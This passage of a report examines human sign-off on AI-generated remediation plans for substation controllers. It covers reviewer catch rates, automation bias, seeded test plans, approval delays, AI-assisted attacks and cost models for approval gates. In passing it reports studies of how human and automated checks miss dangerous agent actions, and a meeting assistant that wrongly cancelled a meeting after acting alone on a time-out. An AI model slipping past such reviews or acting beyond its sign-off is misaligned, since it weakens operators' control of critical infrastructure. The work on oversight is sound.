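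Students who had seen a failure trusted the aid less at first, and their trust recovered slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses. Even as their trust recovered, they kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for the students who had seen no failure.

However, practice has to include the kind of mistake reviewers need to catch. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some students practise with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. In the test, 18% of those students overlooked the first missed alarm, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. But they were no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. This suggests that practising on plans with the wrong firmware version may not help a plant's reviewers notice a missing rollback.

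The study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the benefit may not last long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, but in the example of 1,000 plans, only one plan in 50 on average is harmful, so reviewers would have to stay alert for a long time between harmful plans.

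The difference may come from what the participants learned from the failure. In the life-support simulator, a student who ordered the wrong repair saw the warning light stay red and knew that the aid had been wrong. The programmers had an automatic check that found the defect for them, which may have taught them to rely on the check. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the participants their results, and the share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant saw their results, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from that of ordinary practice.

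A reviewer at a utility seldom learns whether a decision was right, because a plan that fixes the wrong flaw can still run without visible trouble. Reviewers working through practice plans should therefore get the correct answer soon after each decision, with an explanation of any evidence they missed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these results, since practice reduced the errors without eliminating them. It is also a reason not to rely on a warning at the top of the approval form. Up to half of Manzey and colleagues' students followed the wrong diagnosis despite a clear warning.

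### Deciding before seeing the plan

A reviewer could also form an opinion before opening the plan. According to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide for themselves first. A study of time pressure, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (which has the same main title as the 2012 experiments), found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

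The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also judged before seeing the AI's estimate, but this did not always protect them from its errors. They changed their minds in line with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting themselves in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. No experts saw the estimate straight away, so the experiment can't show whether judging first helped.

Before reading the software's remediation plan, a reviewer could spend two minutes listing the systems that depend on the controller and the times when it must not restart. Writing a complete plan first would take too long and defeat the purpose of having the software. With the list, the reviewer would notice if the software's plan omitted, for example, the neighbouring substation. Without it, the reviewer is likely to follow the plan's own steps, as the people supervising website agents did. This shorter exercise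 is only a suggestion, and nobody has measured its effect.

### Explanations and checklists

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, and other research in which they helped because checking the answer was easy compared with solving the whole problem. A paragraph on why firmware X.1.3 is the right choice is the kind of explanation that increases reliance on wrong advice. A link to the line in the manufacturer's advisory that names the controller's model is much easier to check.

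Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more elaborate aid with twelve employees of a technology company, who judged whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly. Half the time they saw an ordinary record of the agent's steps, and half the time they saw a new display. The display listed the requirements of the task, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant evidence. It also listed the agent's assumptions.

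Participants found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a change too small to mean much. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

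The display resembles what a vendor might build for an approval portal, with a row of green ticks beside "compatible", "tested" and "rollback available". It also showed a tick when the agent had wrongly assessed a requirement as met. A checklist that the reviewer fills in from independent documents might work better, but this experiment did not include one. A portal should at least show where each tick came from and leave the box empty if the only source is the program that wrote the plan.

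### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of harmful plans and a second catches 60% of those that remain, 3.2 of the 20 harmful plans get through instead of eight. This assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. Two control engineers with the same training, reading the same summary, will tend to miss the same things. The second may also check less carefully after seeing the first's signature. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

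Anthropic's results allow a rough test of this with a person and a program. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked only six of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands it missed were evidently hard for people too.

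Adding the program to the human review would have raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%. A second check can be very valuable if it catches errors the first tends to miss. At a substation, this is a reason to pair the control engineer with someone from the control room, who knows the outage schedule and the neighbouring sites, before adding another control engineer. Each would have to review the plan before seeing the other's decision. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors such a pair would catch.

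### Simulation results

A simulation can make a hidden error obvious. *OperAItor* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that help chemical plants recover from faults, points out that a control action may be possible by itself and still be wrong for the current state of the process, so someone has to examine how the process responds. A digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of a particular plant, could run a remediation plan and show the reviewer, for example, that the pressure goes outside its limits four minutes after the restart.

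No one seems to have measured how digital twins affect a reviewer's catch rate. The programming study offers indirect evidence, since participants easily noticed a defect when a check failed but missed most defects when it passed. Digital twins therefore probably make the catch rate much higher for errors that the simulation can reproduce. For other errors, a passing simulation could lower the catch rate by giving the reviewer a reason to stop looking.

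A simulation would have revealed the missed dependency at the Hatch plant only if it included the link between the two networks, and someone who knew to include the link would probably have known about the danger already. Simulations are better suited to testing timing and control behaviour, such as whether the backup line still switches in within two seconds.

### Fewer requests

Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of requests can backfire, even though Anthropic's testers got worse as requests mounted up. One group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on each request individually.

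Most participants in the group with rules put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The comparison is imperfect because part of the group with rules joined after random assignment had ended. Still, a control room that fills its list of pre-approved actions with "ask the operator" has decided very little in advance, and the operator may assume that the rule provides some protection.

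The better way to reduce requests is to remove those that don't need a person, such as routine changes to logging. Good sorting also raises the share of harmful plans among those that remain. If software sent 200 of the 1,000 plans to a reviewer, and those 200 contained 18 of the 20 harmful ones, the reviewer would see a harmful plan about once in 11 instead of once in 50. The other two harmful plans would run without review, so sorting helps only if the reviewer catches enough of the 18 to make up for them.

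### How to measure a plant's own catch rate

A plant can't work out its catch rate from ordinary records. In the example of 1,000 plans, the records would show 12 justified refusals, but the eight harmful plans that went through would look like any other approved plan until something broke. An audit of 100 approved plans would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight.

The alternative is to seed the queue with plans that contain known errors. The margin of error, for a measured catch rate p from n seeded plans, is roughly

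```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

The table shows the range that probably contains the reviewers' true catch rate (the 95% confidence interval) if they caught 60% of the seeded plans. The last column applies that range to the 20 harmful plans in the example.

| Seeded plans | Range for the true catch rate | Harmful plans approved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | 4 to 12 |
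| 50 | 46% to 74% | 5 to 11 |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 6 to 10 |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 7 to 9 |

With 20 seeded plans, the plant can hardly tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Even a team that catches all 20 could still be missing about one harmful plan in seven. At two seeded plans a week, it takes about a year to reach 100.

The ranges in the table are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if every decision were independent. If four engineers review 25 seeded plans each, the result depends heavily on those four, and a new colleague could do much better or worse. Utilities with the same controllers could share a set of seeded plans and pool their results, which would also add reviewers.

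The errors a plant seeds to test its reviewers have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half of a plant's harmful plans name the wrong flaw and half miss a dependency, and its reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The true catch rate is 60%. If the plant seeds only plans that name the wrong flaw, because those are the easiest to invent, it will measure a catch rate of 90% and expect two of every 20 harmful plans to get through instead of eight.

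Seeded plans must also be unable to run. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so approving it did nothing. A plant should have a similar safeguard that does not depend on someone remembering to cancel the plan. Reviewers should know that seeding happens but not when. This will probably make them more careful, in which case the measured rate applies only while the seeding continues.

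## How long does approval take, and what can happen meanwhile?

A flaw stays open while the plan to fix it is under review, but most of the delay between a flaw's announcement and its repair usually has little to do with the reviewer. The table follows a firmware flaw in the substation controller, with invented dates counted from the day the flaw became public.

| Stage | What the utility is waiting for | Days |
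|---|---|---|
| Patch release | The manufacturer writes new firmware | 0 to 30 |
| Vendor qualification | The SCADA supplier confirms that its software works with the firmware | 30 to 60 |
| Testing | The control engineer tries the firmware on a spare controller | 60 to 70 |
| Review | The reviewer reads the plan and decides | 70 to 75 |
| Maintenance window | The next planned outage arrives | 75 to 150 |

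Gate delay is the actual repair date minus the date the repair would have happened without the review. Only the reviewer's share of the time can count towards it, and here those five days add nothing. The outage would have been on day 150 either way, so without a reviewer the finished plan would have waited longer for it.

The same five-day review can delay the repair by much more than five days if it makes the utility miss an outage. If the outage had been on day 72 and the next one on day 240, the review would have delayed the repair by 168 days. The utility could avoid this by giving the reviewer the plan during the bench test, leaving only the test results to check at the end.

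A firewall rule needs no new firmware and usually no outage, so a five-day review would make up nearly all the delay in deploying it. Approval time therefore matters most for the quick protective changes that plant operators want to make first.

### Repair times in IT and OT

The best-known repair figures come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026. CyberScoop quotes its main results for flaws in the KEV catalogue. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes in more detail the repair records contributed by the security company Qualys.

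Two later reports also found that repairs were slow. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a report from the rating company Moody's. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Data from | Measure | Latest | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, in CyberScoop | KEV flaws that organisations fixed completely | 26% | 38% |
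| Verizon, in CyberScoop | Median time to fix a KEV flaw completely | 43 days | 32 days |
| Qualys, in Abbasi | Copies of KEV flaws still open 28 days after listing | 35% | 27% |
| Moody's, in Poireault | Median time to patch a known exploited flaw | 87 days | Not given |
| ENISA, in Zorz | IT service providers that took over three months to patch critical systems | 45% | Not given |

Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two count different things. If a company fixes half its laptops by day nine and the last one on day 43, the median time per laptop is nine days, but the whole job takes 43.

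Verizon suggests that the data may reveal a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for repair processes that depend on human triage, change windows and approval gates. Qualys, which sells products in this area, concludes that companies need autonomous repair. The published figures don't separate approval from triage or waiting for a change window, so they don't show that approval in particular is to blame.

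The figures also do not show a fixed limit on repair work. Subtracting the open copies from the totals gives about 38 million copies that organisations closed within 28 days in the first of four annual rounds, and about 343 million in the latest. The backlog still grew because the total grew too. One approval can cover thousands of identical laptops, but this is seldom possible with controllers.

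All of these are IT figures. Huff and colleagues classified the 1,391 entries in the KEV catalogue in August 2025 and found only two for industrial control software, so we can learn almost nothing about controllers from repair times for KEV flaws.

The OT evidence describes patching methods rather than approval times. Parsons cites a SANS survey in which 34% of industrial teams applied vendor-validated patches on a schedule that engineers had defined and tested. For those teams, the schedule probably determines the repair date more often than the reviewer does. Huff and colleagues summarise earlier measurements in which slow industrial patching was attributed to long maintenance windows, vendors' approval requirements and the variety of equipment.

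Nobody appears to have measured how long human approval delays fixes in operational technology (OT). A plant could measure this from its own records by noting when each plan passed its test, when the reviewer decided, and which outage the plant could have used to carry out the plan if no review had been required.

### How a queue of plans grows

A plan can wait for days even if it takes only an hour or two to review, because other plans are ahead of it. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

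```
W = 1 / (μ − λ)
```

Here W is the average time in working days from a plan's arrival to the decision, including the review. Each day, λ plans arrive and the reviewer can handle μ plans. The formula works only if μ is greater than λ.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes plans in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a plan, and that the queue has reached a steady state. It also assumes that plans arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can handle five plans a day.

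| Plans arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 days | 1 |
| 4 | 1 day | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 days | 9 |
| 4.8 | 5 days | 24 |
| 4.9 | 10 days | 49 |
| 5 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

If a reviewer can handle 5 plans a day, an increase of a fifth in arrivals, from 4 plans a day to 4.8, makes the wait five times as long because the reviewer has less spare time to clear a backlog. Suppose the reviewer is off sick for one day. At 4 arrivals a day, the reviewer returns to four extra plans, clears one each day, and catches up in four working days. At 4.8 arrivals, the reviewer can clear only a fifth of an extra plan each day, so catching up takes 24 working days.

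In practice, plans arrive less evenly than the formula assumes. If a manufacturer publishes a batch of advisories that produces 30 plans, the reviewer needs six days to review them, even if nothing else arrives.

Such batches are becoming larger. In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

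If arrivals doubled from four plans a day to eight, the backlog would grow by three plans a day. After 20 working days, 60 plans would be waiting, or 12 days of work.

Doubling the number of recorded vulnerabilities would not necessarily double the number of plans for controllers. Huff and colleagues estimate that 65% of KEV entries could plausibly be present in OT environments, but these are mostly flaws in network equipment or in general software such as Windows, Linux and browsers. The extra plans would therefore mainly concern the workstations and servers around the controllers. Whether they reach the reviewer depends on how the plant has rated those machines.

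Approving fixes for identical devices in batches shortens the queue without removing human approval, because it reduces arrivals. Giving urgent plans priority shortens their wait. At 4.8 arrivals a day, if one plan in ten is urgent and the reviewer interrupts other work to review it, the model gives an average approval time of less than two working hours for urgent plans and about five and a half days for the rest.

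Adding a second reviewer cuts the wait by much more than half. If two equally fast reviewers share the queue of 4.8 plans a day, the average wait falls from five days to about two working hours. But it is hard to find two people who know the same substation.

The reviewer could also work faster. Handling six plans a day instead of five would cut the wait from five days to less than one. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers missed more defects when they spent less time, so hurrying might lower the catch rate.

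### How fast attackers move

A day's wait for approval matters more if attackers can act within hours. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, describes attackers using software in which AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to the alert, the software lets attackers work faster and try more routes into more organisations, without changing their tactics or the vulnerabilities they target.

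The alert contains no timings or incident counts. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

The NCSC came to a similar view on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses were new, but attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC also found the activity noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later tools might be stealthier.

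Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities discovered. Both observations can be true, because many of the attacks used weaknesses such as exposed passwords rather than newly discovered software flaws.

*ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that an FBI notice on ARTEX, one of these attack tools, lists manufacturing and energy among the sectors attacked since August. The attackers may have reached only the companies' office networks and not their controllers.

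Patrick Miller's *AI Attacks on OT* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) cites a Microsoft report on a group that used ARTEX. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. Miller also cites Google, which judged attackers' use of such tools to be at an early stage and unsophisticated, but successful.

The closest figure for OT comes from a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on an isolated industrial network. The models took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the network's edge to the control network, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Crossing a real plant's network could take more or less time, depending mainly on how well its owner has divided it.

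The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is a share of exploitation, not of all new flaws.

When a firmware update has to wait five months for an outage, an extra day for review makes almost no difference, because attacks this fast would have had plenty of time anyway. For an emergency firewall rule, waiting even an hour for an expert could let an attack like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory finish. Automation doesn't guarantee a fast enough response either, since ADS-OT took an average of 90 minutes to contain attacks in Ghanem's simulation.

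CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. This removes the wait for a decision, but a person must still act. A plant that wants a response within minutes at night would have to staff that role around the clock or let software take some of the actions.

### Protection during the wait

While a firmware fix awaits approval, the main ways to protect the controller are to take it off the internet, limit which machines can reach it, and filter out attacks on the known flaw. This filtering is called virtual patching. A firewall in front of the controller inspects the contents of each message and blocks those that match an attempt to exploit the flaw, though the controller's own software stays vulnerable.

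In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) recommends combining virtual patching with segmentation. Industrial devices are good candidates because they often communicate with only a few other machines, so the list of permitted connections can be short. Lee works for Cisco, which sells firewalls, but still considers the approved patch the best option where the owner can apply it.

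Each protection can also disrupt the process, as these examples from the substation show.

| Protection | What it leaves open | How it could disrupt the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing internet exposure | Attacks from inside the utility's network | The control centre polls the site over a mobile connection that uses the same public address, and loses sight of it |
| Segmentation | Attacks from a permitted machine | The permitted list omits the backup control centre, which cannot reach the breakers when the main one fails |
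| Virtual patching | Attacks that the filter does not recognise, or that arrive by another route | The filter mistakes a rare but legitimate command for an attack and blocks it during a fault |

A month of recorded traffic would miss a dependency such as the backup control centre if nobody used the centre that month. A utility can reduce the danger by first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. There may be no time for this during an active attack, so the utility should test its emergency rules in advance, including with the backup centre in charge.

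The firewall can also fail. If it blocks all traffic when it fails, the control room loses contact with the site, and if it lets all traffic through, the controller loses its protection. Operations staff should choose which of these happens, because the right choice depends on what the substation needs from the control room.

Even segmentation may be impractical for some equipment. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that some old systems cannot be isolated from the network without serious operational problems. The article also cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Complete isolation may work for a night, but few plants could sustain it until an outage five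 months away.

Temporary protections also tend to weaken. Lee describes staff and contractors bridging supposedly isolated networks to transfer data or make a quick repair, then leaving the connection in place. If a firmware update is scheduled for October, someone should check in July that the temporary firewall rule still works.

### Workarounds for known exploited flaws

The reviewer may also have no specific workaround to approve. Huff and colleagues found that vendors seldom offer one. For their study, eight analysts went through the whole KEV catalogue in 2025 and recorded whether each entry had a vendor patch, machine-readable instructions, and a workaround or mitigation for owners who could not patch. They also judged how specific and effective the advice was. A second check of 10% of the entries measured how closely the analysts agreed.

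| What the vendor offered besides a patch | Share of KEV entries |
|---|---|
| No advisory found | 11.3% |
| An advisory with no workaround or mitigation | 70.4% |
| Only generic advice | 5.0% |
| A specific workaround or mitigation | 13.4% |

The analysts agreed less often about alternative remedies than about most other questions. Huff and colleagues think this is because the information is hard to find on vendors' websites. The true share with a specific workaround could therefore be somewhat higher than 13.4%, but an owner who needed one quickly would have the same trouble finding it.

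An estimated 65% of the flaws could be present in OT, based on a language model's sorting of the affected products into categories. Of those flaws, 74% can be exploited without any action by a user, such as opening a file, so training staff to avoid suspicious attachments would do little against them.

The team derived its own remedies for 198 flaws relevant to OT. It matched each flaw's description to the attack techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK also lists general defences against each technique, and the team turned these into 252 workarounds and mitigations that an OT owner could carry out, such as blocking all connections except those on a list.

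The team rated network segmentation highly effective against more than half of the techniques it covered. That rating means a measure should prevent or reliably block the exploit. User training and restrictions on web content tended to rate low or medium.

These ratings are expert judgements. The team did not run the exploits against protected industrial equipment, and they call for laboratory validation. They also left a score for change risk to later work, which would cover safety, downtime, vendor support and the difficulty of testing. A program could already generate a plausible workaround this way, but the reviewer would have to work out what the workaround might interrupt.

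### Patch faster or expose less?

Miller argues that exposure matters more than patch speed for control systems, since their owners have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move. He cites a Canadian incident involving a water valve and a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of 134,000 industrial hosts reachable from the internet. The count does not show how many of those hosts were vulnerable or attacked. Exposure is also the only one of BOD 26-04's four questions whose answer the owner can change. Ampyx Cyber sells security services to control system owners.

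In Miller's summary, the NCSC lists leaked passwords, faulty configurations and missing or default authentication as weaknesses that attackers are using. A firmware update fixes few of these, but blocking outside access to a controller makes all of them harder to exploit. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability. That was the most common way in, but most breaches began in some other way.

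The argument for patching quickly is that a barrier may fail, leaving the unpatched controller behind it easy to attack. Rapid7's figure suggests that if a patch takes more than a month, attacks have often already begun. On 1 December, the NCSC advised IT teams both to reduce internet exposure and to patch within hours. It was responding to a test in which two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

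As a rough comparison of faster patching and taking the controller off the internet, suppose an exposed, unpatched controller has a 1% chance of a successful attack each day. Over 150 days, the chance of at least one successful attack is 78%. Patching in half the time lowers it to 53%. If taking the controller off the internet cuts the daily chance to 0.02%, the chance over the full 150 days is 3%.

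The daily chances are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them. Halving the wait has the same effect as halving the daily chance, so removing exposure is better than patching twice as fast if it blocks more than half of the attacks. It very probably does for a controller that anyone on the internet can reach. If the controller was already behind a well-managed firewall, there is little exposure left to remove, and patching sooner may be the better choice.

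Reducing exposure also adds equipment that does need fast patches. Miller recommends putting control systems behind a single managed entry point, which every outside attack then has to get past. Network gateways and firewalls are prominent in the KEV catalogue, so the entry point is a likely target, but it is usually easier to update than a controller. Parsons similarly says that patching the upper levels of a plant's network may be less disruptive if operators can keep using the screens built into the machines below.

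A utility can therefore patch the entry point within days and leave the controllers until their next outage. It must still treat the entry point's restart as a change to the substation, because the control room may lose its connection during the restart. If the substation has two gateways, the utility can update them one at a time, as it would a redundant pair of controllers. A reviewer could approve that procedure once, before the next urgent patch arrives.

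## When does requiring a sign-off lower the total risk?

An approval gate lowers the total risk if the harm that the reviewer prevents outweighs the cost of the review plus the harm that the delay allows. In symbols, the gate pays when

```
p × c × B  >  R + a × D × A
```

On the left, p is the chance that the plan is harmful, c is the catch rate and B is the loss from a bad change. On the right, R is the cost of the review, a is the daily chance of an attack that the fix would have stopped, D is the gate delay in days and A is the loss from such an attack.

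Suppose, for illustration, that a firmware plan for the substation controller has a 5% chance of being harmful, the reviewer catches 60% of harmful plans, and applying a harmful plan costs $2 million. The review then prevents an expected loss of $60,000, or $58,000 after subtracting its own $2,000 cost. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.02% and an attack costs $10 million, each day of delay adds an expected loss of $2,000. Requiring a sign-off therefore breaks even at a delay of 29 days.

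| Case | Loss the review prevents | Cost of each day's delay | Break-even gate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $60,000 | $2,000 | 29 days |
| Catch rate of 20% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 9 days |
| Daily attack chance of 0.1% | $60,000 | $10,000 | 5.8 days |
| Firewall rule that stops nine in ten attacks | $60,000 | $200 | 290 days |

The 29-day figure helps the utility decide whether to have a gate. Letting the plan run unreviewed on day 30 would be a mistake, because skipping the review would not recover the cost of the earlier delay. If the reviewer is due back in three days, the remaining wait costs $6,000 and the review is still worth $58,000.

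The general rule in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) is that software should take a decision back from a person only if the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds how much better the person's decision would be than its own. If that harm does not build up faster over time and the chance of an answer stays the same, a wait that was worthwhile at the start remains worthwhile.

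Software assistants managed meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a time-out that let the assistants act alone after five minutes without an answer, and one of them wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting.

### Reviewing during a wait, and buying time

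A review that finishes before a scheduled outage adds no delay, so it only has to prevent expected losses greater than its own $2,000 cost. If it catches 60% of harmful plans, it meets that threshold when more than one plan in 600 is harmful.

Two published models support scheduling the review during time that would pass anyway. *Security Patch Management*, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, shows that the combined loss to a vendor and its customer is lowest when the vendor's release dates match the customer's update dates. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. This is another reason to send the reviewer the plan during the bench test. But Wang and colleagues assume that every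 answer is correct, so their model can't be used to estimate catch rates.

Effective isolation, such as the firewall rule in the table, extends how long the utility can justify waiting for a sign-off, but it has its own cost. Scerri and colleagues treat buying time as a separate action, which is worthwhile only if it reduces the cost of waiting by more than it costs. The firewall rule saves $1,800 a day, or $18,000 over a ten-day review, so the utility should use it if the expected disruption costs less than that. If losing the control room's view of the controller costs $10,000 a day, disconnecting the two costs five times as much as it saves.

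### Both risks change over time

The simple formula treats the chance of a bad plan as fixed. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, let it fall as other users install the patch and report problems. They recommend patching at the earliest time t when

```
p_fail(t) × cost of a failed patch + cost of patching
    ≤  p_breach(t) × cost of a breach
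```

To estimate the left side, they examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had patches, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems became public within about 17 days, though some took far longer. The rate of new problems dropped noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so they suggested patching at one of those points.

That advice is now dangerous for an exposed machine, because attacks often begin within a week of disclosure, but the reasoning is still useful. Suppose reports from other utilities reduce the chance of a harmful plan from 5% to 3% in ten days. Waiting those ten days adds $20,000 in expected losses from attacks but avoids $40,000 in expected damage from the plan, even if nobody reads it.

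A timer would provide this benefit as well as a reviewer does, so it shouldn't be counted as a benefit of requiring a sign-off. It is also probably smaller for controllers, since few utilities install new firmware within ten days of its release. Other users' experience also can't reveal that this substation relays data for its neighbour. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes a way to learn faster by installing the patch on low-risk systems first.

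The chance of an attack changes too, usually in the other direction. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware Patch Scheduling*, Zhang and Li trained neural networks to predict whether exploit code for a flaw would be available by each of the next 30 days. The predictions were right about 75% of the time for day 1 and 82% for day 30. Their scheduling program then ordered 390 flaws in one electric utility's software for patching. By their own measure, total risk was 60% lower than when patching by CVSS score and 56% lower than when patching the oldest flaws first.

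Some of that advantage follows from the design, because the program minimised the same measure the team used to judge it. The count of flaws patched before exploit code appeared is more convincing. Their method patched 296 in time, compared with 249 when the utility's groups of machines were patched in order of their combined CVSS scores. However, the model leaves out the harm from bad patches, and the existence of exploit code doesn't mean anyone will attack this utility.

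The break-even time can shorten as the chance of attack rises. If the daily chance is 0.02% for ten days and then rises to 0.1% because exploit code appears, the original case breaks even after 13.8 days instead of 29. AI may make that rise happen sooner. In a model from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), developing exploits faster greatly increases the share of systems that attackers can reach, while writing patches faster helps little because most of the delay comes from deploying them.

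### How sure should the software be?

Several models use the software's own confidence to decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that software should ask a person when its chance of being right is below

```
1 − cost of asking / cost of an error
```

If a review costs $2,000 and an error costs $2 million, the software should request sign-off unless its confidence in the fix is at least 99.9%. This threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right and answers without a costly delay. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors and sign-off delays the fix by ten days, the threshold falls to about 98.2%, because a slow and fallible review is worth less.

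The software also needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight older language models on predicting human decisions such as loan approvals. The models averaged 75% to 80% accuracy, but they behaved as if their accuracy were anywhere from 76% to 97%. After training, one small model applied the threshold almost perfectly when its prompt contained a reliable accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made the right choice about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but a plant would have to supply the error rate from its own records.

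*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also accounts for how errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In its example, a person should review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm from each is a third of the review cost, and every action if the harm exceeds that cost. The substation's firmware plan has an expected harm of $100,000, so under this model a person should review it too. But the model leaves out the share of errors a reviewer catches, so the result would be the same even if the reviewer caught none.

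In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could check a draft completely in 27 minutes, and missing an error meant losing 10 hours. Checking every line therefore saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The checks in that experiment never missed an error. If they had caught only 60% of errors, the threshold would have been 7.5%.

### What the simple formula omits

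Reviewers sometimes refuse sound plans. Suppose the reviewer in the original case refuses 5% of them, and each refusal leaves the flaw open for another 60 days. This adds an expected cost of about $5,700 per plan and reduces the break-even delay from 29 days to 26. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes this kind of error in its test of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both, along with the cost of each outcome.

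One bad plan can also reach many identical controllers. The CrowdStrike outage is an extreme example of this on ordinary computers. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites a Guardian report that put its cost to US Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. If the substation's plan covers 50 controllers, both the possible damage and the attack risk are 50 times as large, so the break-even delay stays at about 30 days. But 50 simultaneous failures could cost much more than 50 separate ones, because the utility would run out of crews and spare parts. If they cost three times as much, the break-even delay rises to about 90 days.

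If updating one controller first reveals every fault, a bad plan costs $2 million instead of $100 million or more, but the other 49 controllers remain exposed during the review. Requiring a sign-off then breaks even at a review time of only about 14 hours. In practice, the first update won't reveal faults that depend on another site's wiring or on the evening load, so the reviewer should concentrate on differences between the sites.

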